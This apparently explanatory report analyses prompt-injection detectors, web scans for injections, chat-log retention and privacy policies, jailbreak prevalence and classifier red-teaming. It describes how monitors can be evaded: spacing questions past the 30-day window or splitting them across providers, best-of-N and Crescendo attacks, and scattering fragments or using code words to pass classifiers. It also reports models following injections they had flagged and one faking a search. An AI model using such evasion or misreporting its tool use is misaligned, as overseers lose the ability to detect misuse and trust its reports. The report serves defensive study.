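The first part uses binary cross-entropy (BCE), a standard penalty for giving a page the wrong label. The second part penalises the detector if it doesn't score the attacked page clearly higher than its clean copy. For text, the researchers set m, the desired gap, to 0.5 and λ, the weight of this penalty, to 0.75. With these settings, the second part adds about 0.64 if the attacked page scores 0.2 higher, and 0.06 if it scores 3 higher.

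The text detector is trained on the passage around each injection and the matching passage from the clean page. In use, the location of any injection is unknown, so the detector scores overlapping sections of 512 tokens and takes the highest score. This keeps the rest of a long page from obscuring a short injection.

The pairs may have introduced a new clue to which pages were attacked. A model rewrote nearly all the longer text on each page but left the injection unchanged, so the detector could learn to notice a passage that doesn't sound like the text around it. Pairing can't remove this clue, because only the attacked version contains such a passage. A test on pages that hadn't been rewritten would show how much the clue matters, but the reported results are for rewritten pages.

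### Detection and false alarms

The researchers tested BrowseSafe-Guard and 16 general or specialised models on 9,175 pairs kept out of training. The table gives results for the HTML view. The true positive rates are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures. The last column comes from a separate experiment with the Markdown view and shows how often a model flagged an injection as an attack but followed it when acting as an agent.

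| Model | True positive rate | False positive rate | Flagged the injection but followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 22.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25.3% | 19.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (answered pages only) | 90% | 6.5% | 12.7% |

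Most of the large models caught nearly every attack but also flagged between a seventh and a quarter of the clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 raised far fewer false alarms but missed a fifth of the attacks. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify 42% of the attacked pages and 18% of the clean ones. Counting refusals as flags raises its false positive rate to 23.6%.

If 1,000 out of a million pages contained an injection, BrowseSafe-Guard would catch about 980 of them and raise about 13,500 false alarms. GPT-6 Astra would catch about 965 and raise about 143,000. The smaller BrowseSafe-Guard is also cheaper, at about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the large models.

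The detector was less accurate on Markdown, where it caught 94% of attacks and flagged 7.4% of clean pages. A stricter threshold reduced the false positive rate to 0.9%, but the detector then caught only about 84% of attacks. When BrowseSafe-Guard screened pages for an agent, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 97.9% to 91.2%, a loss of about one task in 15 even when nobody was attacking.

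Different views also revealed different attacks. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, caught 74% of attacks in its best text view, but it caught 88% when a flag in any of the three text views counted as a detection. However, checking several views would produce more false alarms.

### Recognising an injection and following it anyway

In the agent experiment, 15 models tried to complete a user's task on the attacked pages. They followed an injection in 11,035 cases, and in 74% of these the same model had flagged the page as an attack in the separate detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 did this on about one page in five.

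In the detection test, the model had instructions to look for attacks, but the agent test's prompt didn't mention them and instructed the model to finish the user's request without stopping for confirmation. A model that can recognise an injection may not check for one while working on another task. This is a good reason to run a separate detector before the agent reads a page.

The agent test probably exaggerates the danger. GPT-5.4 judged the results and was told to count any movement towards the attacker's request as a success, even if the model only adopted a tone that the injection had asked for. Another test counted an attack as successful only if it achieved the attacker's whole goal. In that stricter test, the original injections, replayed unchanged, worked on 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks, depending on the model, while versions that a program revised after each failure worked on 31% to 95%.

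Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, also found models that recognised an injection and still followed it, but saw only six cases in 5,200 trials. One model warned about an instruction to switch to German and then did so. The models only summarised pages and had no tools, so the results aren't directly comparable.

### What the filter and the judges leave out

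BrowseSafe++ can include an attack only if Perplexity's classifier flagged it or it matched one of the 25 cues. Attacks with unfamiliar wording were the most likely to pass both checks, and they are also the most useful for studying new techniques. This may partly explain why the set labels 96% of its injections as explicit and only 1% as stealthy. Attackers may also prefer blunt instructions, but the data aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. A random sample of pages that neither check had flagged would help to show what they missed.

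Models also made most of the later decisions. The six votes determined which pages contained an injection, and people then reviewed about 10% of the rewritten pages. GPT-5.5 cast two of those votes, so the set is more likely to contain attacks it can recognise than ones it would miss, which makes its 98% true positive rate partly circular.

The models' answers also depend on the prompt. When the researchers built the pairs, they used Claude Sonnet 5 to check the pages and kept only pairs whose clean version it judged harmless in every view. In the later test, with a different prompt, Sonnet 5 flagged 21% to 28% of the clean pages. Some of the false alarms may therefore come from the detection prompt rather than from difficulty understanding the pages.

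Perplexity has an interest in the results because it makes both the agent and the detector that ranked first. BrowseSafe-Guard was also trained on thousands of examples from the same collection, while the large models received only a general prompt, so the detector might do worse on other data. eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps* reports that testers from the security company Lasso got 36% of their attacks past Perplexity's earlier detector within hours. Lasso also has a commercial interest, and its figure doesn't apply to the new detector.

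### What scans of the public web found

Khodayari and colleagues measured injections without relying on any company's agent. They searched 1.2 billion pages from October 2025 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 known phrases. They found 27,860 matches and, after a manual review, confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. This is a minimum, because the search couldn't find injections that used other wording, and the archive leaves out most pages that require a login.

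BrowseSafe++ collected 15,387 injections in total, including those from two further sources. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of them, and the most common template instructed the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Only 13 injections were meant to steal data. Many came from website owners who wanted to keep AI programs away, including 4,093 meant to protect personal or copyrighted material and 3,096 meant to identify bots.

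The judges in BrowseSafe++ looked for any instruction that tries to divert an agent from its task. A website owner's instruction telling AI programs to stop reading could meet that definition even if the owner meant no harm, so some of the "attacks" in the task-disruption category may be defences.

The two studies also differ on where injections appear. Khodayari and colleagues found that about 87% were invisible to people, while most of those in BrowseSafe++ are in ordinary text. Half of the injections they found were in HTTP headers, technical details that a server sends with a page. None of the four views in BrowseSafe++ includes these headers, which explains part of the difference. BrowseSafe++ also required an injection to appear in a screenshot, which probably widened the gap.

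In *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google describes a similar search of Common Crawl. Most of the first matches were harmless discussions of prompt injection, such as research papers and security articles, so Google used Gemini and then human reviewers to remove them. The remaining injections were mostly pranks or attempts to promote a business or deter AI agents. Google found few attempts at data theft and none that used advanced methods on a large scale.

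Google repeated the search on several versions of the archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. This is better evidence of growth than the combinations in BrowseSafe++, because Google searched the same kind of source each time. But Google doesn't give the underlying numbers or say whether it adjusted for differences in archive size. The search also excluded most social media, and neither scan could reach the private emails and shared documents in BrowseSafe++, where attacks may have grown at a different rate.

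## Consent, retention and who may read the conversations

Every search described so far depends on stored conversations, and many users would not expect a stranger to read theirs. Users of the public research services agreed to let their conversations be published in return for free access to a model. Users of commercial assistants can often stop a provider from training on their messages, but they usually can't refuse safety monitoring. Some business customers want their provider to store nothing, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about whether that was still safe with their most powerful models. By the autumn, both were moving towards a compromise in which the customer keeps the records and the provider's software searches them.

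### What visitors to the public collections accepted

*WildChat* reports that the dataset's makers asked visitors for consent twice. Visitors first had to accept an agreement covering their messages, the replies, and technical details of their device and connection. It allowed the makers to use this data for research and product development, share or publish it, and keep it "for as long as necessary". A second window then asked only about publication. Zheng and colleagues explain that LMSYS-Chat-1M relied on a single step, in which visitors had to accept the website's terms of use, including permission to release their conversations.

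The second window makes it harder to agree to publication without noticing. But anyone who refused lost free access to GPT-4, so some people probably agreed without thinking much about who might read their chats. Neither service required an account, so someone who later asked for a conversation to be removed would have difficulty proving it was theirs. Removal also wouldn't delete copies that other people had already downloaded.

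Zheng and colleagues tried to remove every conversation that contained identifying information, and left the text of the others unprocessed. WildChat kept the conversations and deleted the personal details, using Presidio, a Microsoft program for finding personal data, along with rules for names, phone numbers, email addresses, credit cards and web addresses in at least ten languages. The second approach is more useful for studying jailbreaks, because a user's false claim to be an editor, for example, stays in the text after her name is deleted, but it also leaves more private material in the collection.

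*Trust No Bot* (2024) examines how much personal information people disclosed in WildChat. Identifying details appeared even in translation tasks (48%) and code-editing tasks (16%), probably because people paste in whole documents. Someone who wants a letter translated also shares any details it contains about the sender and the people it mentions, but WildChat's two consent screens covered only the user.

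*Trust No Bot* also found that searching for identifiers misses sensitive subjects, such as sexual preferences and drug use. Suppose a bookshop customer asks for a novel about recovery and mentions that she is the only vet on a small island and has just left an alcohol clinic. Her message contains no name, number or address, but her neighbours would recognise her. A program could also delete the job, the island and the clinic, but attackers often build their pretexts from such details, and a researcher who studies false professional claims needs to see the profession.

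The hashed network addresses in *WildChat* help researchers follow an attacker from session to session, but they can also link everything an ordinary user revealed in separate chats. Facts that are harmless alone may identify someone in combination. This casts doubt on the paper's claim that nobody can feasibly trace a conversation to an individual because the release contains only hashed addresses and locations no finer than a state.

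### Training and safety monitoring in commercial terms

Developers connect their software to OpenAI's models through its API. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in. By default, it keeps abuse-monitoring logs of all API use for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs the logs to prevent harm. These logs may contain prompts, replies and the results of safety classifiers.

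Consumer terms change often, but in late 2025 the largest providers could all keep some chats for a time, whatever privacy choices the user made. Anthropic asked users of its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats. It kept the chats for up to five years if they agreed and normally for 30 days if they didn't, but it could keep chats that its safety systems had flagged for two years in either case. ChatGPT users could switch off training in their settings, but OpenAI kept even "temporary" chats for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google had people review some Gemini conversations and kept those for up to three years, even if the user deleted their history.

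A user who refuses training has not refused storage or human review. Training and review also overlap, because a provider that trains a jailbreak detector on flagged conversations is training a model on its users' messages. Promises about training usually concern the main models that answer users.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider does not store a customer's prompts and replies after processing them. This arrangement is mainly for approved businesses. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists all the company's consumer plans, including the paid ones, as ineligible.

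Under ZDR, safety classifiers can still examine each request as it arrives, and they can detect some gradual manipulation. OpenAI's servers don't store the earlier turns of a conversation, so the customer's program normally sends them again with each new message, which lets a classifier examine the whole exchange up to that point. The classifier can't compare that exchange with other conversations.

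Anthropic considered this inadequate for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. From June 9, 2026, it required customers using these models, including through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, to let it keep prompts and replies for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives an example of what the company wanted to catch: best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Espionage and extortion campaigns also become visible only across many requests.

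The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored. For the businesses it affected, Anthropic said staff could not read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could read them through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system flagged something. Each access went into a log that the reviewers could not alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

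Best-of-N attacks are a good reason to keep some record of earlier requests, but perhaps not all the text. A burst of hundreds of requests from one account would show up in usage counts, which OpenAI, for one, does not treat as customer content. On the practice platform Crucible, the number of requests was one of the best signs of an automated attack. Slow attacks spread across seemingly unrelated requests are a stronger reason to keep the text.

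### OpenAI's alternative and Anthropic's revision

On August 19, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would continue to offer zero data retention with its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) accepts Anthropic's main premise that some serious misuse is visible only across several interactions. It proposes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems compare related interactions without letting OpenAI's staff read them. If the systems find a problem, OpenAI learns its category and severity, while the customer receives a full alert and can choose whether to share the conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the announcement with Anthropic's policy.

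The contrast is smaller than it seems. OpenAI's current documentation requires customers who combine ZDR with PSP to set up storage they control, so the conversations are still kept after the request ends, but on the customer's servers. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. In his view, the companies disagreed about where to keep the evidence, since Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case itself and OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the evidence.

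Anthropic soon moved closer to OpenAI's position. On September 1, it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* says the announcement followed concerns from business users. With EFS, customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse or stolen access keys, and sends alerts to the customer. The Stack points out that monitoring is still compulsory.

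Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why businesses had objected. A company that gives its data to another supplier may have to notify all its clients and change its contracts. Some companies also handle legally privileged documents or drug-safety reports that only certain employees may read. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including all the US banks that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

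As of November 2026, the 30-day rule still applied by default to six models, including the new Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Eligible businesses could use the Fable models with ZDR for their internal applications until EFS was ready for them, but Anthropic could withdraw this option, for example in response to misuse.

OpenAI's promise has exceptions too. Even under ZDR, it keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review, because the law requires it to report such material. It may also make some models unavailable with ZDR for a particular customer, after written notice. Under "Private Retention", it then stores encrypted content on servers it manages, and people review it only if the law requires them to. Under "Safety Retention", OpenAI may keep flagged content and have its staff read it to investigate or prevent severe risks. The August statement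 that OpenAI's staff would not see even flagged conversations therefore doesn't hold for every customer approved for ZDR.

### Four questions in four sessions

Suppose the bookshop's assistant runs on a model from one of these companies. The customer who split the murder mystery into four harmless questions, such as who had a key to the library and who is left-handed, now asks each one in a separate session. The table shows what would happen under each arrangement.

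| Arrangement | Can software compare the four sessions? | Who stores the text? | Who can read it after an alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZDR with separate checks on each request | No | Nobody, unless the shop keeps its own logs | Nobody at the provider |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Yes, if they fall within 30 days | Anthropic or the cloud company | A few approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic's EFS, with all its options | Yes, if they fall within the rolling window | The shop | The shop's staff |
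| OpenAI's ZDR with PSP | Yes | The shop | The shop's staff, while OpenAI sees the category and severity |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | Only the parts that OpenAI keeps | OpenAI, in encrypted form | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | Only the parts that a classifier flags | OpenAI | OpenAI's staff |

Safety Retention would probably miss this customer, although it gives OpenAI's staff the most access of the three OpenAI arrangements. It keeps only content that a classifier flags, and each of these questions looks innocent. Under Private Retention, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests. If OpenAI kept a random tenth of those other requests, the chance of keeping all four questions would be one in 10,000.

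A customer could also get around the 30-day rule by asking one question every 11 days. The fourth would arrive on day 33, three days after Anthropic had deleted the first. Sending half the questions to another company's model would get around all six arrangements, since none involves comparing traffic between providers.

Storing the text makes a comparison possible, but the software still has to recognise that a question about a key and a question about left-handedness are related. The two companies' announcements give no detection or false positive rates. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had said little about how PSP would handle false positives. A customer can appeal by sharing the conversations with OpenAI, so a business that OpenAI wrongly suspects may have to reveal the material it wanted to keep private.

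### Who has to trust whom

Under the 30-day rule, the shop has to trust Anthropic to delete the text on time and to control its reviewers. If the shop keeps the text, it still has to trust the software that searches it, because a "narrow" safety signal could in principle contain more information than the provider promises.

In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, discusses technical ways to reduce this dependence. They include confidential computing, which processes data in a part of the hardware that the machine's operator can't read, and remote attestation, which gives outsiders cryptographic evidence of what program is running there. He also lists difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are a particular problem for jailbreak detection because detectors need them often, and each update replaces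 the program that the customer has checked.

The provider also has to trust the customer. This seems reasonable if a thief has stolen the customer's access key, since the customer can easily tell which requests came from its own staff. It works badly if the customer is responsible for the misuse. Under an arrangement like EFS, alerts about the biology platform in Anthropic's misuse report would have gone to the platform's operator, who had the most reason to ignore them. Anthropic could approve only customers it trusts, but they might still resell access to strangers.

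OpenAI would at least receive the category and severity of an alert, and could suspend the account. But it could not tell from a category such as "biological risk" whether the user was a vaccine researcher or someone trying to make a weapon, which is hard to judge even from the full text.

Customer-held records also make it harder to learn about new jailbreaks. A provider that receives only a category doesn't see the wording of the attack, so it can't generate variants for training, as Peng and colleagues did in their rapid-response experiments. The shop could share the prompt, but it may have no time to investigate and little reason to help protect other businesses. Businesses with strict confidentiality rules may be the least willing to share, even though their conversations may be the ones that most attract capable attackers.

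### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to chat logs when someone could link the conversations to identifiable people. It excludes truly anonymous data but generally still covers data with hashed addresses if the hashes single out people whom someone could identify.

Purpose limitation requires a company to collect personal data for specific, stated purposes and not to use it later for incompatible ones. A company that keeps messages to detect abuse can't simply reuse them for advertising. The GDPR treats scientific research as a compatible purpose if suitable safeguards are in place, so jailbreak researchers have more freedom to reuse the messages than marketers do.

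A company also needs a legal basis for each use. Consent suits a research collection, but people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Few attackers would consent to monitoring, so a provider is more likely to rely on its "legitimate interests", such as preventing fraud. It must then show that the monitoring is necessary and that users' rights do not outweigh its interests. Broad staff access is harder to justify if software can find the same misuse with fewer people reading the chats.

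Data about health, sexuality, religion and political opinions has extra legal protection, and legitimate interests alone are not enough to justify processing it. Users often mention these subjects, as the disclosures in WildChat show, so a provider can't easily monitor conversations without also processing sensitive data.

The GDPR's storage limitation principle requires that identifiable data be kept no longer than necessary for its purpose. It doesn't set a number of days, so a provider that chooses 30 must be able to justify that period. Researchers may keep data longer with safeguards, which matters for studies of drift because they compare old attacks with new ones. Storing the data with the customer doesn't remove these duties. Apeksha Kaushik, a Gartner analyst, told CBINEWS that whether such systems comply with the GDPR would depend on the details of their design and on regulators'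 guidance.

### The ChatGPT log orders

Courts can also override a provider's deletion policy. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted to search ChatGPT's output for copies of their articles. In May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those from chats that users had deleted themselves. The order did not affect ZDR customers, because OpenAI stored none of their conversations.

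The general duty to preserve new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, but OpenAI had to keep the conversations it had already saved. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

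These orders are the best practical argument for storing nothing. Users who deleted their chats had no reason to expect that a lawsuit between two companies would preserve them, or that the other side's lawyers and experts might study some of them. Removing names from the sample reduces the harm, but *Trust No Bot* shows why it can't eliminate it. EFS and PSP offer less protection against such orders than plain ZDR, because a court could order a business to preserve or produce the records in its own cloud account.

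### Access for outside researchers

The main argument for wider access is that outsiders currently can't check what providers report, and the public collections are too old and unrepresentative to use for this. Zheng and colleagues say companies withhold their logs largely to protect their competitive position, a reason that shouldn't carry much weight with the public.

Privacy should carry more weight, because most users did not agree to let academics read their messages, and many messages are about other people who gave no consent. Supporters of access can answer that researchers don't need the raw text for every question. A provider could run the researchers' analysis and return checked totals, as Anthropic did in its 2026 pilot, though cluster summaries can also leak private details. The provider could also rewrite the text around an attack, as Perplexity did for BrowseSafe++.

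These methods work less well for jailbreaks, because the exact wording often matters and publishing it can help other attackers. The WildChat paper prints one of the seven popular jailbreak templates it studied and offers the others to people who can show that they need them for safety research. Providers could do something similar with confirmed attacks, after removing the payload and any personal details. Outsiders could then test a provider's claims about the attacks it had found, although they still wouldn't know how many it had missed.

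### Routine human review

Human reviewers can correct software's mistakes in both directions. Anthropic says in its announcement of EFS that a person can confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. But this means someone reads messages that may concern an illness, a divorce or a client's secrets. Users who know this may avoid asking for help they need, and each additional reviewer is another person who could misuse the access.

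Access logs and strict limits on who may read flagged chats partly address this objection. But reviewers who see only what a classifier has flagged won't discover what it misses. They could find missed cases by reading a random sample of all conversations, though this is the most intrusive form of review because nearly everyone in the sample would be innocent.

Whether random review is worthwhile depends on how common the missed attacks are. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one attack, reviewers must read a number of conversations equal to about three divided by the attack's frequency. If one conversation in 365 is a jailbreak, the rate Piet and colleagues found for WildChat's prompts, about 1,100 conversations are enough. If a new technique appears in one conversation in 100,000, reviewers must read about 300,000, which would take 5,000 hours at a minute each. Random reading can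 therefore help check for common failures, but for rare techniques it would expose hundreds of thousands of user conversations to find one example. A provider could reduce that number by having reviewers read the conversations on which detectors disagree, plus a small random sample.

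## Chat logs compared with red-teaming and synthetic attacks

The amount of a log that reviewers must read depends on how common jailbreaks are. Researchers who searched some of the same collections report very different numbers, mostly because their samples differed in size and they counted different things. Developers can also get attacks without reading anyone's conversations, by paying people to attack a model or having models and algorithms write the attacks. Logs are the best evidence of what users try, but they contain few of the most dangerous attacks, and a new model has no logs before its release.

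### Why the counts of jailbreaks differ

| Study | Material searched | Count | Share | What counted as a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piet and colleagues | About 19,700 WildChat prompts | 54 | 0.27% | A single message with a reusable exploit, confirmed by hand |
| *WILDTEAMING at Scale* | WildChat, about a million conversations | 8,981 | At least 0.9% | A flagged single-turn prompt that got a harmful answer from Tulu2 |
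| Creo and colleagues, successes | 2,224,629 conversations in six collections | 36,288 | 1.6% | Toxic text from both the user and the model |
| Creo and colleagues, failures | The same six collections | 73,941 | 3.3% | Toxic text from the user only |

The first two counts differ by a factor of 166, mostly because the sample sizes differ. The shares differ by a factor of three or somewhat more, which different definitions could explain. Piet and colleagues counted only universal jailbreaks. When they relabelled jailbreaks from forums, they judged about a third to be universal, so a similar proportion in WildChat would account for a threefold difference.

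Both teams replayed the prompts on a small model, but Piet and colleagues then removed blunt requests by hand, while *WILDTEAMING at Scale* relied on automatic filters.

Even the larger WildChat count is incomplete. The WildChat paper reports that seven popular templates alone appeared 9,845 times, more than the 8,981 prompts WildTeaming kept. WildTeaming's filters must have removed hundreds of uses of well-known jailbreaks, perhaps because they appeared in longer conversations or failed on Tulu2.

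Creo and colleagues did not replay any of the conversations. Their toxicity rule also counts insults and explicit stories that contain no exploit. Two of their six collections come from red-teaming events.

Suppose a bookshop customer pastes in a crude murder scene from his own novel, and the assistant continues it in the same style. Creo and colleagues would probably count this as a successful jailbreak. WildTeaming would count it if Tulu2 also wrote something harmful. Piet and colleagues would not count it, because the scene can't be reused to make a different request. None of the three would count the user who politely pretends to be an editor and works towards the ending over an afternoon.

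Therefore, no single figure gives the number of jailbreaks in the logs. The lowest share is the most useful to a provider that wants to block circulating templates, though it is a minimum. The highest share mainly measures how much toxic language users write.

### Replaying old conversations on new models

OpenAI's test of WildChat, mentioned at the start, used deployment simulation, a method described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers take a random conversation, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, checks the reply for about 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tools. After the release, the researchers check real replies in the same way and compare the rates of misbehaviour with those in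 the simulation.

To measure the error, they divide the larger of the predicted and real rates by the smaller. If the simulation predicts 30 bad replies per 100,000 and the real rate is 10, or the reverse, the error is 3. A count of zero would make the division impossible, so for K bad replies out of N they use a rate of (K + ½)/(N + 1) instead of K/N.

For three GPT-5 models, the average prediction error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would behave better in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sheahan and Carroll, who included two older models, found that 95% of predictions from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Predictions with this much error can distinguish a common failure from a rare one, but they can't show whether a small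 change to a model made it safer.

In WildChat, Sheahan and Carroll saw a failure that did not exist when its users wrote their messages. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its search tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had looked something up. The rate of this "calculator hacking" on WildChat was similar to the rate in real use.

WildChat contains few long tasks, which helps explain why predictions based on it were worst for agent-related categories. About 67% of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. But the age of the data may not be the only cause. Even with recent conversations, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between their test setup and the real service.

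Recent conversations were still more useful for predicting changes in misbehaviour than OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of difficult real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts. Difficult prompts can reveal failures but are a poor guide to how often they will occur. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

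Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behaviour in the WildChat replies of models from several companies. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. Surprisingly, the two methods agreed on which model behaved worse in 53 of the 55 possible pairs. Ordinary chats may therefore reveal how a model behaves under pressure, but Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as invented facts and poorly judged refusals.

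### Can old logs reveal new attacks?

These results support using WildChat to study how models reply, but not to find new attacks, because the simulation reuses the original user messages. Like the tactics in WildJailbreak, those messages can test a new model only against old techniques.

Replaying is also less realistic for manipulation over several turns. If GPT-3.5 complied with an attacker's first three messages, the new model has to continue from answers it might never have given. If the new model had refused the second message, a real attacker would have tried something else. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but they were predicting misbehaviour across ordinary traffic, and attackers probably react to refusals more than most users do.

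The rates from real conversations may also miss some attackers, because the ChatGPT data excludes Temporary Chats, business and developer traffic, and people who opted out of model training. Someone planning serious misuse has an obvious reason to prefer those options.

### What people invent when asked

Researchers can look for new techniques by asking people to write jailbreaks. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this with 92 participants from varied backgrounds. People with little knowledge of language models often succeeded, and some used patterns that the researchers had not found in 448 jailbreaks collected from forums and other websites. The models are now old, so these successes provide little evidence about current defences, but the study shows that ordinary people can invent attacks that aren't yet in public collections.

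Yu and colleagues then built an AI assistant that changed a failed prompt, checked the reply and tried again. It turned 729 of 766 failed prompts (95%) into successful ones, which is another reason for developers to keep failed attempts in their logs.

When researchers ask people to attack a model, they know what the participants are trying to do and don't have to wait for an attack to appear in a log. But participants told to write a jailbreak will write one even if they would never have thought of doing so. The tactics in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* came from users whom nobody had asked, so they are better evidence of what people do for their own reasons.

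### Published attacks against complete systems

Synthetic attacks often look stronger than they are because researchers test them on a model alone, while a deployed model usually has filters that check the prompt, the reply or both. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025; Findings of ACL 2026), Xin, Chen and colleagues tested ten published attack methods against six such filters, using 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on similar topics.

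The table shows results for two attacks on GPT-4 Turbo. Crescendo escalates over several turns, and CodeChameleon disguises the request as a programming task. The last column gives the share of harmless requests that each filter flagged in a separate test without jailbreaks.

| Filter | Crescendo undetected | CodeChameleon undetected | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 22% | 47% | 5% |
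| LlamaGuard | 4% | 21% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 52% | 0% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 3% | 100% | 12% |
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model | 1% | 1% | 14% |

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack. PromptGuard's results make this trivially true, because it flagged every harmless request too. It did much better in the test by Piet and colleagues, so its threshold or the sensitive topics may explain the false positives. The results for o3 and LlamaGuard support the conclusion better, though both also flagged some acceptable requests. The filters' mistakes included flagging a request for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology.

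An undetected attack may still have failed on the model. Without a filter, CodeChameleon succeeded on 54% of the requests, and OpenAI's tool missed 47% of its attempts. From these two figures alone, the share of attempts that both succeeded and escaped detection could be from 1% to 47%.

The study is good evidence that high success rates against a model without filters exaggerate the danger of a published attack. It is weaker evidence that filters can stop attackers, because the attack programs did not try to get past them. In BrowseSafe++, injections worked far more often when a program revised them after each failure, and jailbreaks would probably improve in the same way. The most accurate filter, o3, is also slow and expensive for routine use, at about seven seconds and one cent per attack.

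### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic used both synthetic attacks and human attackers who adapted. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters meant to stop universal jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The method starts with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and prohibited subjects. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and prohibits purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes questions and answers of both kinds. Programs then translate, reword and disguise them with known jailbreak techniques. One classifier trained on these examples checks prompts. Another checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

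Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that would get detailed answers to ten dangerous questions. About 183 took part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours. None of their 113 reports described a method that got answers to all ten questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 an hour, not counting the cost of its own staff.

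The prototype was unusable because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. An improved version, trained for chemical weapons only, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. It blocked more than 95% of the attacks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the paid testers had attacked only the prototype, so their failure is not direct evidence about the improved version.

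The testers found a software bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. No set of prompts was designed to reveal it. But the testers also pursued goals that a real attacker would not share. In many of the best-scoring reports, they reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or got very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms. These tactics earned points from the automatic grader but would be of little use to someone trying to make a weapon.

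Later testers broke the older design in more serious ways. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that some split a question into pieces and scattered them through a longer text, while others had the model answer in code words that look harmless without the question. Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt. To save compute, Anthropic added a lightweight first check that uses the model's internal activations and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier.

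The table compares the versions. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
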